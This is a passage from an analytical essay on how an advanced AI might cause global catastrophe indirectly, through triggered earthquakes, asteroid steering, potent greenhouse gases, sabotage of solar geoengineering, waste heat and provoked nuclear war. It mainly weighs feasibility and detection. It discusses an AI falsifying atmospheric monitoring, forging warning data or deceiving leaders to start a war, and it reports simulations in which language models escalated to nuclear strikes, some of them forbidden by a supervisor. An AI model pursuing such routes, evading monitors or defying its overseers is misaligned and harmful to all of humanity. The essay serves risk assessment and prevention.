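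McGarr and Majer (2023), in *The 2017 Pohang, South Korea, Mw 5.4 main shock was either natural*, replied that the relation was never meant for this kind of earthquake. In Bommer and Verdon's terms, the distinction is between *driven* earthquakes, in which most of the energy comes from the pumping or extraction, and *triggered* earthquakes, in which the fluid starts the slip but most of the energy was already in the fault. A triggered rupture can run far beyond the rock that the fluid reached. British coal mining, which probably drove its earthquakes, never produced one above magnitude 3 despite its long history. Fracking in Lancashire, which seems to have triggered its earthquakes, produced one of magnitude 2.9 after only three wells.

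McGarr and Majer also thought the Pohang earthquake might have been natural. Fourteen months earlier, a natural earthquake of the same magnitude had struck Gyeongju, about 40 kilometres away on the same fault system. However, most published studies attribute the Pohang earthquake to the geothermal project. *Assessing whether the 2017 Mw 5.4 Pohang earthquake …* (*Science*, 2018) concluded that the fluid had gone directly into a fault zone close to failure. William Ellsworth, a Stanford geophysicist who studied the case, told Stanford News there was "no doubt" that the project had caused the earthquake.

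Bommer and Verdon further weaken the defence of McGarr's relation by pointing out that most of the earthquakes he used to check it were probably triggered too. And if an earthquake is classed as triggered because it exceeds the limit, no earthquake could count against the limit. *Induced earthquake magnitudes are as large as (statistically) expected* (2016) proposes instead that the largest earthquakes at injection sites fit the ordinary statistics of natural ones, with no upper limit. Injecting more fluid would then matter mainly because it causes more earthquakes, each with a small chance of being large.

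So the estimate of 1,300 cubic kilometres of fluid is not a reliable barrier to triggering a magnitude 9 earthquake. At the Pohang ratio, an earthquake of that size would need about 2.7 cubic kilometres, and a runaway rupture might need much less. The maximum size of a triggered earthquake depends mostly on the fault.

That would still be hard to achieve. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen where one plate slides beneath another, on faults that are hundreds of kilometres long and mostly under the sea. The attacker would need a fault that was already close to slipping along much of its length, and would have to get the fluid to it. Most industrial wells are shallow compared with the depths at which large earthquakes begin. The wastewater-induced earthquakes above magnitude 5 that Bommer and Verdon examined extended at least 6 kilometres down, and usually 8 to 10, which required some natural connection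 between the injected layer and the harder rock below. One of the largest earthquakes linked to injection, at Pawnee, Oklahoma, in 2016, was magnitude 5.8, and a magnitude 9 earthquake has about 60,000 times its seismic moment.

Even a successful attempt to trigger an earthquake might only change the date of one that was coming anyway. The damage would also be mostly regional. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake and tsunami killed more than 200,000 people in over a dozen countries but did not threaten global civilisation.

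### Waves made with explosives

An attacker might try to cause a tsunami without an earthquake. New Zealand's army investigated this during the Second World War in a programme called Project Seal, led by Thomas Leech, the dean of engineering at Auckland University. Soldiers dammed a valley north of Auckland to make a test pool 365 metres long and 60 metres wide. According to New Zealand Geographic's *Making waves*, they carried out about 3,700 experiments in seven months, using explosive charges from a few grams to 270 kilograms.

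Leech concluded that a tsunami bomb was theoretically possible. The Independent reported that, according to the project's files, senior American defence officials thought it could be as deadly as the atomic bomb. But the army cancelled its planned full-scale ocean tests as victory in the Pacific became more certain, and the project wound down in January 1945. Experiments in a pool could show that explosions make waves, and perhaps how the waves grow with the size of the charge, but they were a poor guide to how waves would behave after crossing an ocean and a continental shelf.

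Hydrogen bombs later made much larger waves feasible, and American military researchers took up the question again. In 1967 the oceanographer William Van Dorn pointed out to the Defense Department that waves from an explosion in deep water break when they reach the continental shelf, the shallow seabed around a continent, often far from land. This "Van Dorn effect" could be dangerous for ships and submarines on the shelf, but it protects the coast, because the waves lose much of their energy by breaking, and more through friction with the seabed, before they arrive.

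Waves from an explosion differ from a natural tsunami mainly in their length. A great earthquake lifts or drops the seabed over hundreds of kilometres, making waves long enough to cross an ocean and a continental shelf with much of their energy intact. An explosion pushes water out of a far smaller area, so its waves are shorter and steeper. They also spread out in a growing ring and separate into a train of smaller waves. In deep water, the height of the largest wave is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so a wave 10 metres high at 10 kilometres would be about 1 metre high at 100 kilometres.

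This method also doesn't trigger a larger release of energy, because calm water has none stored. The bomb has to supply all the energy, and an attacker with a bomb that big could do more damage by using it on a city. An underwater slope about to collapse would be different, but the attacker would have to find one.

### Turning an asteroid towards Earth

Asteroids carry a huge amount of energy, and a small change of course can decide whether one hits the Earth. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that planetary defence is dangerous because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, and far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it. Since large impacts are rare, Sagan and Ostro thought the risk of misuse could be greater than the natural risk. They wanted astronomers to keep searching for asteroids but opposed building deflection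 systems before anyone needed them.

In September 2022 NASA showed that the first part of this, moving an asteroid, is possible. Its DART spacecraft, which weighed a little under 600 kilograms, crashed at about 6 kilometres per second into Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success. Rock thrown off the surface acted like rocket exhaust and made the push several times stronger than the crash alone would have.

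Even so, DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. A lone asteroid that got the same push would take about 75 years to drift one Earth radius (6,400 kilometres) if it moved in a straight line. In an orbit around the Sun, a push along the direction of travel also changes how long each orbit takes, which can make the drift about three times faster and cut the time to about 25 years.

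Dimorphos is also much too small to cause a global catastrophe. *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Mani, Erwin and Johnson, 2023) reproduces NASA figures in which an asteroid 140 metres wide devastates a region and one a kilometre wide might cause a global catastrophe. Asteroids a kilometre wide hit Earth about once every 700,000 years. An asteroid of that size has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so it would take about 300 DARTs to change its velocity by as much. For an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, the size NASA associates with mass extinction, it would take nearly 300,000.

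A nuclear explosion could push much harder than DART, and a close pass by a planet can magnify a small change of course. An advanced AI might be very good at finding orbits where this happens, but few large asteroids pass close enough to be useful.

Steering an asteroid into the Earth is also harder than deflecting one, because a defender can settle for any miss, while an attacker has to bring the asteroid to one point in space at the right time. The Earth moves by its own diameter in about seven minutes. Before DART hit its target, nobody knew how much the rock thrown off by the impact would add to the push. An attacker would probably need several corrections over many years.

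Other people would have those years to notice. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and ground-based telescopes measured DART's effect within weeks. A rocket launch is hard to hide, and an asteroid that changed course for no natural reason would attract attention. Other countries could then try to push it away again. The catalogue is much less complete for smaller asteroids. Mani and colleagues estimated that there are more than 25,000 over 140 metres wide and that NASA would need over 30 years to finish finding 90% of them at its existing rate. Someone could therefore discover an asteroid in secret, but it would most likely be too small to harm the whole world directly.

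Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers a deliberate asteroid impact unlikely because anyone who wanted to cause harm on Earth would have easier ways to do it. This seems right for an attacker who wants quick results. It is less conclusive for a patient AI that wanted to kill everyone, since few of the easier ways could do that. But an AI that could run a fleet of heavy spacecraft for decades without interference would already have so much power over the world that it would have little need for an asteroid.

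Small asteroids may be more dangerous because of how people react to them. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which one exploded in the atmosphere or hit the ground and prompted some military reaction. If a government mistook such an explosion for a nuclear attack and launched its missiles in response, the missiles would cause the destruction.

### Stored energy, triggers and detection

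The table compares the three routes. The earthquake figure is the energy released as seismic waves, and the asteroid figure is calculated for a rocky object moving at 20 kilometres per second.

| Route | Energy already stored | Size of trigger | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 9 earthquake from injected fluid | About 480 megatons, on a few very large faults | Possibly small if the fault is about to slip, otherwise up to 1,300 cubic kilometres of fluid | Moderate: wells are visible but ordinary, and the cause may stay in dispute |
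| Wave from an explosion | None | The bomb supplies all the energy | Very high, and immediate |
| Asteroid a kilometre wide | About 60,000 megatons | Hundreds of DART-sized impacts, or nuclear explosives, usually decades ahead | Very high, with years to respond |

An asteroid has by far the most energy, but it is the slowest route and one of the easiest to detect. An earthquake would be the easiest to disguise, though it would do much less damage outside its region. An attacker could hide a well among thousands of legitimate ones, and experts might argue for years about the cause, as they did over Pohang. Greater intelligence would help most with finding a fault that is ready to slip, but the stress on a deep fault is very hard to measure. At Pohang, the best estimate of how close the fault had been to failure came from the earthquake itself.

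## Heating or cooling the planet

The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times the power that humanity uses, and sends nearly the same amount back to space as heat. A lasting imbalance of a few per cent would change the climate everywhere, so a climate route could cause worldwide damage more easily than an earthquake could. The earlier steps are harder, because in most versions somebody has to run a very large industry for years in view of other people.

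Scientists measure a disturbance of this kind as *radiative forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by a gas, aerosol or other agent, in watts per square metre (W/m²). The eventual warming is roughly

ΔT = λ × ΔF

Here ΔF is the forcing and λ is about 0.8 °C per W/m², give or take a third. That value includes feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 W/m², so it warms the planet by about 3 °C.

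### Potent greenhouse gases

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or the climate. Its lead researcher wrote in Scientific American that speeding up ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more per tonne than carbon dioxide, and he wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave humans nowhere to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as calling this "a true extinction threat", but saying it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental".

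These gases are potent partly because they absorb heat at wavelengths that the rest of the air lets through. Carbon dioxide already blocks most of the heat at the wavelengths it absorbs most strongly, so an extra tonne of it adds little warming.

Many of them also last a long time. If a gas has an average lifetime of L years, the share still in the air after t years is

e^(−t/L)

CFC-11, one of these gases, has a lifetime of about 57.5 years. The Associated Press (2018) reported that natural processes remove roughly 2% of it a year. About 18% of a release would remain after a century, compared with about 90% for a gas with a lifetime of 1,000 years. Almost as much of such a long-lived gas would build up from a slow release as from a sudden one, and closing the factories that made it would not bring the temperature back down for many generations.

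A rough check suggests that RAND's figure may be too low. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated in 2021 that all the chlorinated, fluorinated and similar gases in the air produced a forcing of about 0.4 W/m². Those gases weigh about 30 megatonnes. Ten times as much would give about 4 W/m², the same as doubling carbon dioxide, and about 3 °C of warming. That would be a catastrophe on top of the warming that has already happened, but much of the planet would stay habitable. The warming could be greater, because some of the gases are stronger than the average, "a few hundred" megatonnes could mean 800 or 900, and a hotter climate may respond more strongly to each extra watt. But leaving no refuge even near the poles would probably require the worst case on all three points.

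Even 300 megatonnes is far more than factories now make in a year. UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, received reports of almost 596,000 tonnes of phased-out ozone-depleting substances produced in 2024, largely as raw material for other chemicals. At that rate, making 300 megatonnes would take about 500 years. The figure leaves out the newer refrigerants, many of which are also powerful greenhouse gases, but even at five times that output, it would take a century. RAND's researcher instead compared the amount with plastic, which the world produces in greater mass every year. That comparison shows that an industry of this size is physically possible, and gives an idea of how many factories, ships and workers somebody would have to hide.

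### Whether anyone would notice

The best evidence on hiding emissions comes from CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foams. Because it damages the ozone layer, countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing it by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

In 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that somebody was probably still making it. Their evidence came from air measured at remote sites, far from any factory:

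- The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half.
- The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so this pointed to a new source in the north.
- At Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, autumn air that carried more CFC-11 began to carry more of other industrial chemicals as well. Wind records traced some of this air back to eastern Asia.

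Based on these changes, a simple model of the atmosphere gave an estimate that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from a base of 54,000. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in the stratosphere could account for up to half of the apparent rise.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China announced new inspections and enforcement, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* by NOAA, the American agency that runs the remote sites. NOAA (2021) reported that annual global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes.

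The table sets that discovery beside the RAND scenario. The last row assumes that somebody spreads 300 megatonnes over 20 years.

| Source of gas | Tonnes a year | Years to reach 300 megatonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2012 | 13,000 | About 23,000 |
| CFC-11 emissions at their peak in the late 1980s | 350,000 | About 860 |
| Reported production of phased-out substances in 2024 | 596,000 | About 500 |
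| RAND scenario over 20 years | 15,000,000 | 20 |

Scientists noticed a change in CFC-11 emissions less than a thousandth the size of the one the scenario requires. CFC-11 has no natural source, so its measurements contain much less natural noise that could hide an attack than measurements of the weather, whose irregularity MacDonald thought in 1968 would conceal one. A release of 15 megatonnes a year would be detectable within months, when it had added perhaps 0.1 W/m² of radiative forcing.

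Still, more than five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication, and Rigby and colleagues could trace only part of the rise because there were too few stations near other likely sources. Emissions of HFC-23, another potent greenhouse gas, are also partly unexplained. The gas escapes as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. UNEP (2026) found that measured emissions in 2023 exceeded reported ones by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, about the same gap as the year before, and the known sources do not explain the difference.

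Air monitoring also cannot detect gas that has not been released. By 2019, up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 may have been held in foams and other products in eastern China. In the RAND scenario, as The Sociable describes it, the AI stockpiles gas and then releases it all at once. But a stockpile of 300 megatonnes would be very hard to keep secret. Stored as a liquid about as dense as water, it would fill 3,000 oil tanks of 100,000 cubic metres each. A leak of only 0.01% a year would release 30,000 tonnes annually, more than twice the rise that Montzka and colleagues found.

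An AI might try to falsify the measurements instead. It would have to fool more than one monitoring network, and another laboratory could retest the flasks of air that some stations collect. Perhaps the more serious weakness of monitoring is that somebody has to act on a warning. The government in Beijing could send inspectors to Shandong, but if an AI controlled the state where the factories stood, or had its protection, other countries might know what was happening and still need a war to stop it. An AI in that position, though, would have won most of its contest with humans before it released any gas.

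### Artificial cooling and the danger of stopping

Governments facing rapid warming might try to cool the planet. The best-studied method is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or some other material to form a thin haze of particles in the stratosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does. To cancel the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, the haze would have to reflect a little over 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

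An attacker could in theory cool the planet enough to ruin harvests by using aircraft to spread a haze that reflects sunlight. This would require a large fleet flying constantly, which other countries would see and could try to ground, and the haze would thin soon after the flights ended. A small, brief action could do more damage if people already depended on such a haze to keep the planet cool.

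The haze hides warming while carbon dioxide, the cause, keeps building up, so the hidden warming can grow for as long as the programme runs. If the flights stop and nobody resumes them, that warming arrives quickly, which is called *termination shock*. If the haze had been hiding 2 °C of warming, climate models suggest that much of it would return within one or two decades, several times faster than the planet is warming now. Farmers and ecosystems would have far less time to adapt than if the same warming had happened without the haze.

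A world in this position would resemble the loaded avalanche slope, because people would have built up the hidden warming themselves over decades and an interruption would release it. An AI might disable the aircraft, start a war that grounded them, or persuade the governments involved to stop paying, all without making any gas itself.

Baum and two co-authors described the worst version in 2013 and called it a "double catastrophe". A disaster such as a war or a pandemic causes society to collapse, which ends the cooling programme. Rapid warming then hits people who have just lost their governments, trade and much of their food supply. Many communities could survive either disaster alone, but the warming would come when they were least able to deal with it. Baum and his co-authors considered extinction a plausible worst outcome, and they used the scenario to argue for cutting emissions and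 building communities that could feed themselves. They thought the decision to use artificial cooling depends on whether a double catastrophe is more likely than a catastrophe from climate change alone.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied in 2018 that earlier writers had studied how bad termination shock would be but had hardly asked how likely it was. The haze takes months to thin, which gives governments time to restart the programme. A country could keep spare aircraft in several places, and if a few powerful countries ran the programme together, any of them could carry on alone. Almost every government would have a strong reason to restart, since its own people would suffer from the warming. Parker and Irvine concluded that such a system should withstand all but the most extreme catastrophes.

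The two arguments overlap, because the extreme catastrophes that Parker and Irvine exclude include a collapse that destroys several countries' ability to fly aircraft. The main disagreement is about how often such a collapse would happen. Parker and Irvine's reply works well against a storm, a strike or a terrorist attack on one airfield. It works less well against an intelligent opponent, who could look for something that all the backups share, such as their software. But the opponent would have to keep every capable country from restarting the programme for years, which would be difficult if it relied on piloted aircraft and ordinary sulphur.

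The size of the shock also depends on how much warming the haze hides. Tang and Kemp (2024) think that a small, well-coordinated programme could carry negligible risk, but they call that an optimistic scenario. They worry most about the latent risk of heavier use, which would make the climate more dependent on political and economic systems that can fail. An advanced AI that became the programme's trusted adviser could increase the danger long before any sabotage if it recommended, deliberately or by mistake, more cooling than governments could safely stop.

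### Solar geoengineering in 2026

No country has a cooling programme large enough that ending it would noticeably warm the planet. Ordinary air pollution does hide some warming, perhaps half a degree, which would appear if industry suddenly collapsed. The largest commercial effort is Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023. It has raised 75 million dollars to develop its own reflective particles and the aircraft systems to spread them, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), and it hopes governments will become its customers. A smaller American company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" and sends up balloons of sulphur dioxide, but on too small a scale to have a measurable effect on global temperature.

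Stardust planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April 2026. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported objections from scientists, including Douglas MacMartin of Cornell University, who thought the company was moving far too fast. The UN biodiversity convention places something like a moratorium on large-scale use, but it does not clearly forbid small commercial research.

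*Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge from geoengineering, while the rules lag behind. Rivals running competing programmes might have the spare capacity that Parker and Irvine want, but they might not agree to use it together. The fear that a lone actor could take control of the climate looks weaker, since *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to do so.

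An AI could not cause termination shock today. It could do so only after governments had offset a large amount of warming, which would probably take decades of flights. Governments could limit the danger by keeping the cooling small and cutting emissions at the same time.

### Waste heat from machines

Machines could also overheat the planet without changing the atmosphere, because nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, describe an AI that keeps building power plants and factories for its own purposes. As a side effect, the heat from these machines makes the Earth too hot for people.

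The amount of industry this would take is easy to work out. The Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight on average. Suppose that machines released another 10%:

0.1 × 240 W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or about 12,000 terawatts

Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, so this is roughly 600 times present energy use. To find the warming, treat the Earth as a simple radiating body. Seen from space, it gives off heat as if its temperature were 255 kelvin (−18 °C), and the heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of temperature. To shed 10% more heat, it has to warm by a factor of 1.1^(1/4), or about 1.024:

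255 × 0.024 ≈ 6 °C

This estimate leaves out feedbacks. The extra heat is 24 W/m², so the value of λ that gives 3 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide would give about 19 °C. Scientists estimated that value for much smaller changes, so 19 °C is only a rough indication of how severe the warming could be. Even the warming estimated without feedbacks would be a global catastrophe, and 19 °C would make most of the places where people now live deadly in summer.

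The speed depends on how fast the machines multiply. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take over 300 years to increase 600-fold, but if an automated industry doubled in size every year, it would take a little more than nine years.

Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario also needs a very large source of energy. Burning all the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would supply 12,000 terawatts for only about six weeks. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they add much less heat than the amount of power they produce. The scenario therefore needs something like fusion power on an enormous scale, or sunlight collected in space and beamed down, and no company runs a commercial plant of either kind. An AI able to build them might also prefer to put its factories in space, where there is more sunlight and they would not heat the Earth,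 especially as computers work better when they are cool. The scenario is most plausible if the AI cares more about growing quickly than about leaving the Earth in good condition.

Waste heat is only loosely an indirect route, because the AI's own machines would cause the destruction. It belongs with the side effects that Turchin and Denkenberger expected from a mature AI, one that already controls the Earth. Waste heat might kill people after such a takeover, but the AI would first need some other way to take control. At a tenth of the full output in the calculation, the machines would use 60 times as much energy as humanity does now and warm the planet by about 2 °C. People would have seen the power plants long before that, and could have stopped the construction if they still had the power to do so.

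## Starting a nuclear war between states

A nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people in a day, whereas heating or cooling the planet would take years of industrial work. Nuclear-armed states have already built the missiles and planned how to use them, so an AI would only have to cause a decision to launch, whether on purpose or through a fault.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) compared this route with weapons that an AI might operate directly. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. By that standard, they thought swarms of lethal drones were unlikely to cause one soon, partly because a 2019 forecast predicted that the whole world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. That forecast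 has proved far too low, since millions of small attack drones have been used in the war in Ukraine. But a single nuclear weapon can kill hundreds of thousands of people, and states already have thousands of them.

### From a sensor to a launch order

*Nuclear command and control* is the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. It also has to stop anyone from using them without permission. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, pieced together the American procedure from public sources:

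1. A satellite picks up the heat of a missile's exhaust, or a radar picks up the missile in flight. Operators hold a "Missile Display Conference" to investigate.
2. If a second type of sensor also shows an attack, officers hold a "Threat Assessment Conference" and judge how confident they are that it is real.
3. If they are highly confident, they call a "Missile Attack Conference" and brief the president and the secretary of defense.
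4. The leaders decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles can destroy their ability to organise a response.

Crews then check that the order is genuine, and fire. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, points out that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Leaders have up to half an hour to respond if the missiles come from another continent. If a submarine fires from near the coast, they may have effectively no time between confirming the attack and having to respond.

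Leaders may also change how much evidence they need before launching. Under *launch under attack*, both satellites and radar must show missiles. Under *launch on warning*, one of the two is enough, which saves time but lets more false alarms through. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the United States and Russia use the stricter policy in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis. If so, warnings are checked least when leaders are most ready to believe them. However, governments keep their real policies partly secret, and a leader can always wait out an apparent attack and rely on the weapons that survive.

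An *inadvertent* war starts when a false alarm convinces one state that it is under attack and it launches what it believes is a counterattack. Maas and colleagues also describe *catalytic* escalation, in which a third party provokes a war between two others. An AI pursuing its own goal could be that third party.

### How AI could cause a war without holding a weapon

RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI might make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a weapon. AI could do so at several points, which require very different abilities.

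The simplest route is a false warning from software that misreads satellite or radar data. No country has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones, and it might fail on a real signal unlike any in the simulations. A forged warning would be harder to produce because the forger would have to make the satellite and radar data agree, which probably means breaking into separate, well-guarded systems at the same time.

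AI could also give leaders bad advice. A planning system might rank a first strike above waiting because its developers gave it a poor measure of success, or because it underestimated the other side's response. People often trust a machine's recommendation too much, especially when they have no time to check it. The system could then in effect make the decision, even though a human formally kept control.

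Deception might work more slowly. A phone call between the two governments would probably expose a fake video of a president announcing an attack, but months of forged documents and invented provocations could convince leaders or voters that a rival was preparing for war. Language models' skill at persuasion, which researchers have tested directly, would matter more here than access to military computers.

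Someone who broke into military communications might frighten a state into a nuclear launch by cutting the link between its warning centre and its leadership, without having to forge a launch order that would pass the crews' checks. Maas and colleagues note that some states use the same systems for nuclear and conventional forces, so a cyberattack meant to disrupt conventional operations could look like the start of a nuclear strike. Even spying could look like that, because the victim may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to copy data or disable something.

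Finally, AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without any error or intrusion. Nuclear states hide missiles in submarines so that they can still retaliate if an enemy strikes first. If AI could find the submarines by combining data from sonar, satellites and cheap underwater drones, a first strike might seem worth trying. The oceans are large and noisy, so it is far from clear that this would work well enough. But Maas and colleagues stress that a state only has to *believe* that its weapons are exposed. It might then shorten its checks before launch, spread out its missiles or decide to strike first itself.

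A state with this fear might also automate retaliation. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators, if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.

### The alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), a siren sounded and the word "Launch" flashed on a screen. The satellites had reported one American missile, and they soon reported four more. US-Soviet relations were very bad, because less than four weeks earlier Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner carrying a member of the US Congress.

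Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

He could not have launched anything himself. If he had passed the warning on as real, his superiors would still have had to believe it, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order an attack. He stopped the alarm at an early stage by using his knowledge of how a war would probably begin, which was not built into the satellite system. In principle, engineers could write that knowledge into software, but only if they thought of it beforehand. An officer can doubt the whole system for reasons that nobody listed.

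A human check is also less reliable than Petrov's story makes it seem. He later said that he had been only about half sure the alarm was false. It helped that the alarm was implausible. A capable forger would have shown him hundreds of missiles and matching radar data, and the same reasoning would have led him to believe the attack was real.

### How often a false alarm could start a war

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the chance of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks an unwanted outcome into the events that must occur together or separately for it to happen. In its simplest form, their model is

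R = A × P × L

A is the number of serious false alarms per year, P is the chance that officers report one to the leaders as a probable attack, and L is the chance that the leaders respond by launching. R is then the expected number of inadvertent wars per year. If the alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one such war in T years is 1 − e^(−RT).

The model treats calm periods and crises separately and adds the results. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation. The rate of serious alarms is higher in the crisis column because, during a crisis, an unexplained signal from a single sensor may be enough to count as one.

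| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | 98% | 2% |
| Serious false alarms, yearly rate | 0.5 | 10 |
| Chance that officers pass one up | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that leaders launch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Contribution to R | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The total risk is about 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. In this example, crises take up only about a week of each year but account for 99% of that risk.

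Barrett and colleagues based the model's inputs on American records of false alarms from 1977 to 1983 and on estimates from earlier research. The causes of past alarms included weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time. Barrett and colleagues also included the possibility that a state might mistake a terrorist's nuclear bomb for an attack by its rival. Some inputs, especially the chance that a leader would launch, are little more than guesses, because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm. The model therefore gives each input a range instead of a single value.

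AI could raise or lower any of the three factors. If better software halved the number of false alarms and changed nothing else, it would halve the risk. But if officers and leaders came to trust the software so much that P and L both doubled, the risk would double even with half as many false alarms. A military that counted only false alarms would wrongly conclude that the new system was safer.

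The formula works less well for a deliberate attack, because an attacker would choose the moment. In the example, one false alarm has a 1 in 50,000 chance of starting a war in a calm period and a 1 in 200 chance in a crisis. A forgery convincing enough to guarantee that officers passed it up the chain of command during a crisis would have a 1 in 20 chance. It would still usually fail, and a failed attempt would warn both sides that somebody was interfering. An AI trying to start a war might therefore do better to create a crisis first and then wait for an ordinary mistake to start the war.

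The researchers also used the model to identify two possible ways to reduce the risk. The first was to give leaders more time to tell a submarine attack from a false alarm, for example by keeping missile submarines away from the other country's coast. The second was to lower alert levels for part of the time. Their organization, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, cautioned that someone should first check whether either change would make a deliberate nuclear attack more likely.

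### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have tested what language models do when they play or advise leaders in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment in which eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three situations (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

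All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the 14 turns. Nuclear attacks were rare in all but one model. In the calm scenario they made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one in any scenario. But they made up about 7% of the actions of a raw version of GPT-4, without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The reasoning it generated for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it."

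Those models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of 12 newer ones found similar problems, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden, and that better reasoning did not prevent them.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

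Every game included nuclear threats or displays of force. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, on 12 of them, Gemini on 11 and GPT-5.2 on 9. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing badly.

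GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when the game had a deadline. It used them as one of the six sides it played without a deadline and as all eight sides it played with one. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, real nuclear decisions have very short deadlines, so a test without one could make a model look safer than it is.

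*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. In the last round of a board game, each model advised a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions said the leadership expected to win, and they did not mention civilians or morality. In one version, the country was already certain to win, so a strike would gain it almost nothing. Five of the nine models still launched in 79 to 100% of English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

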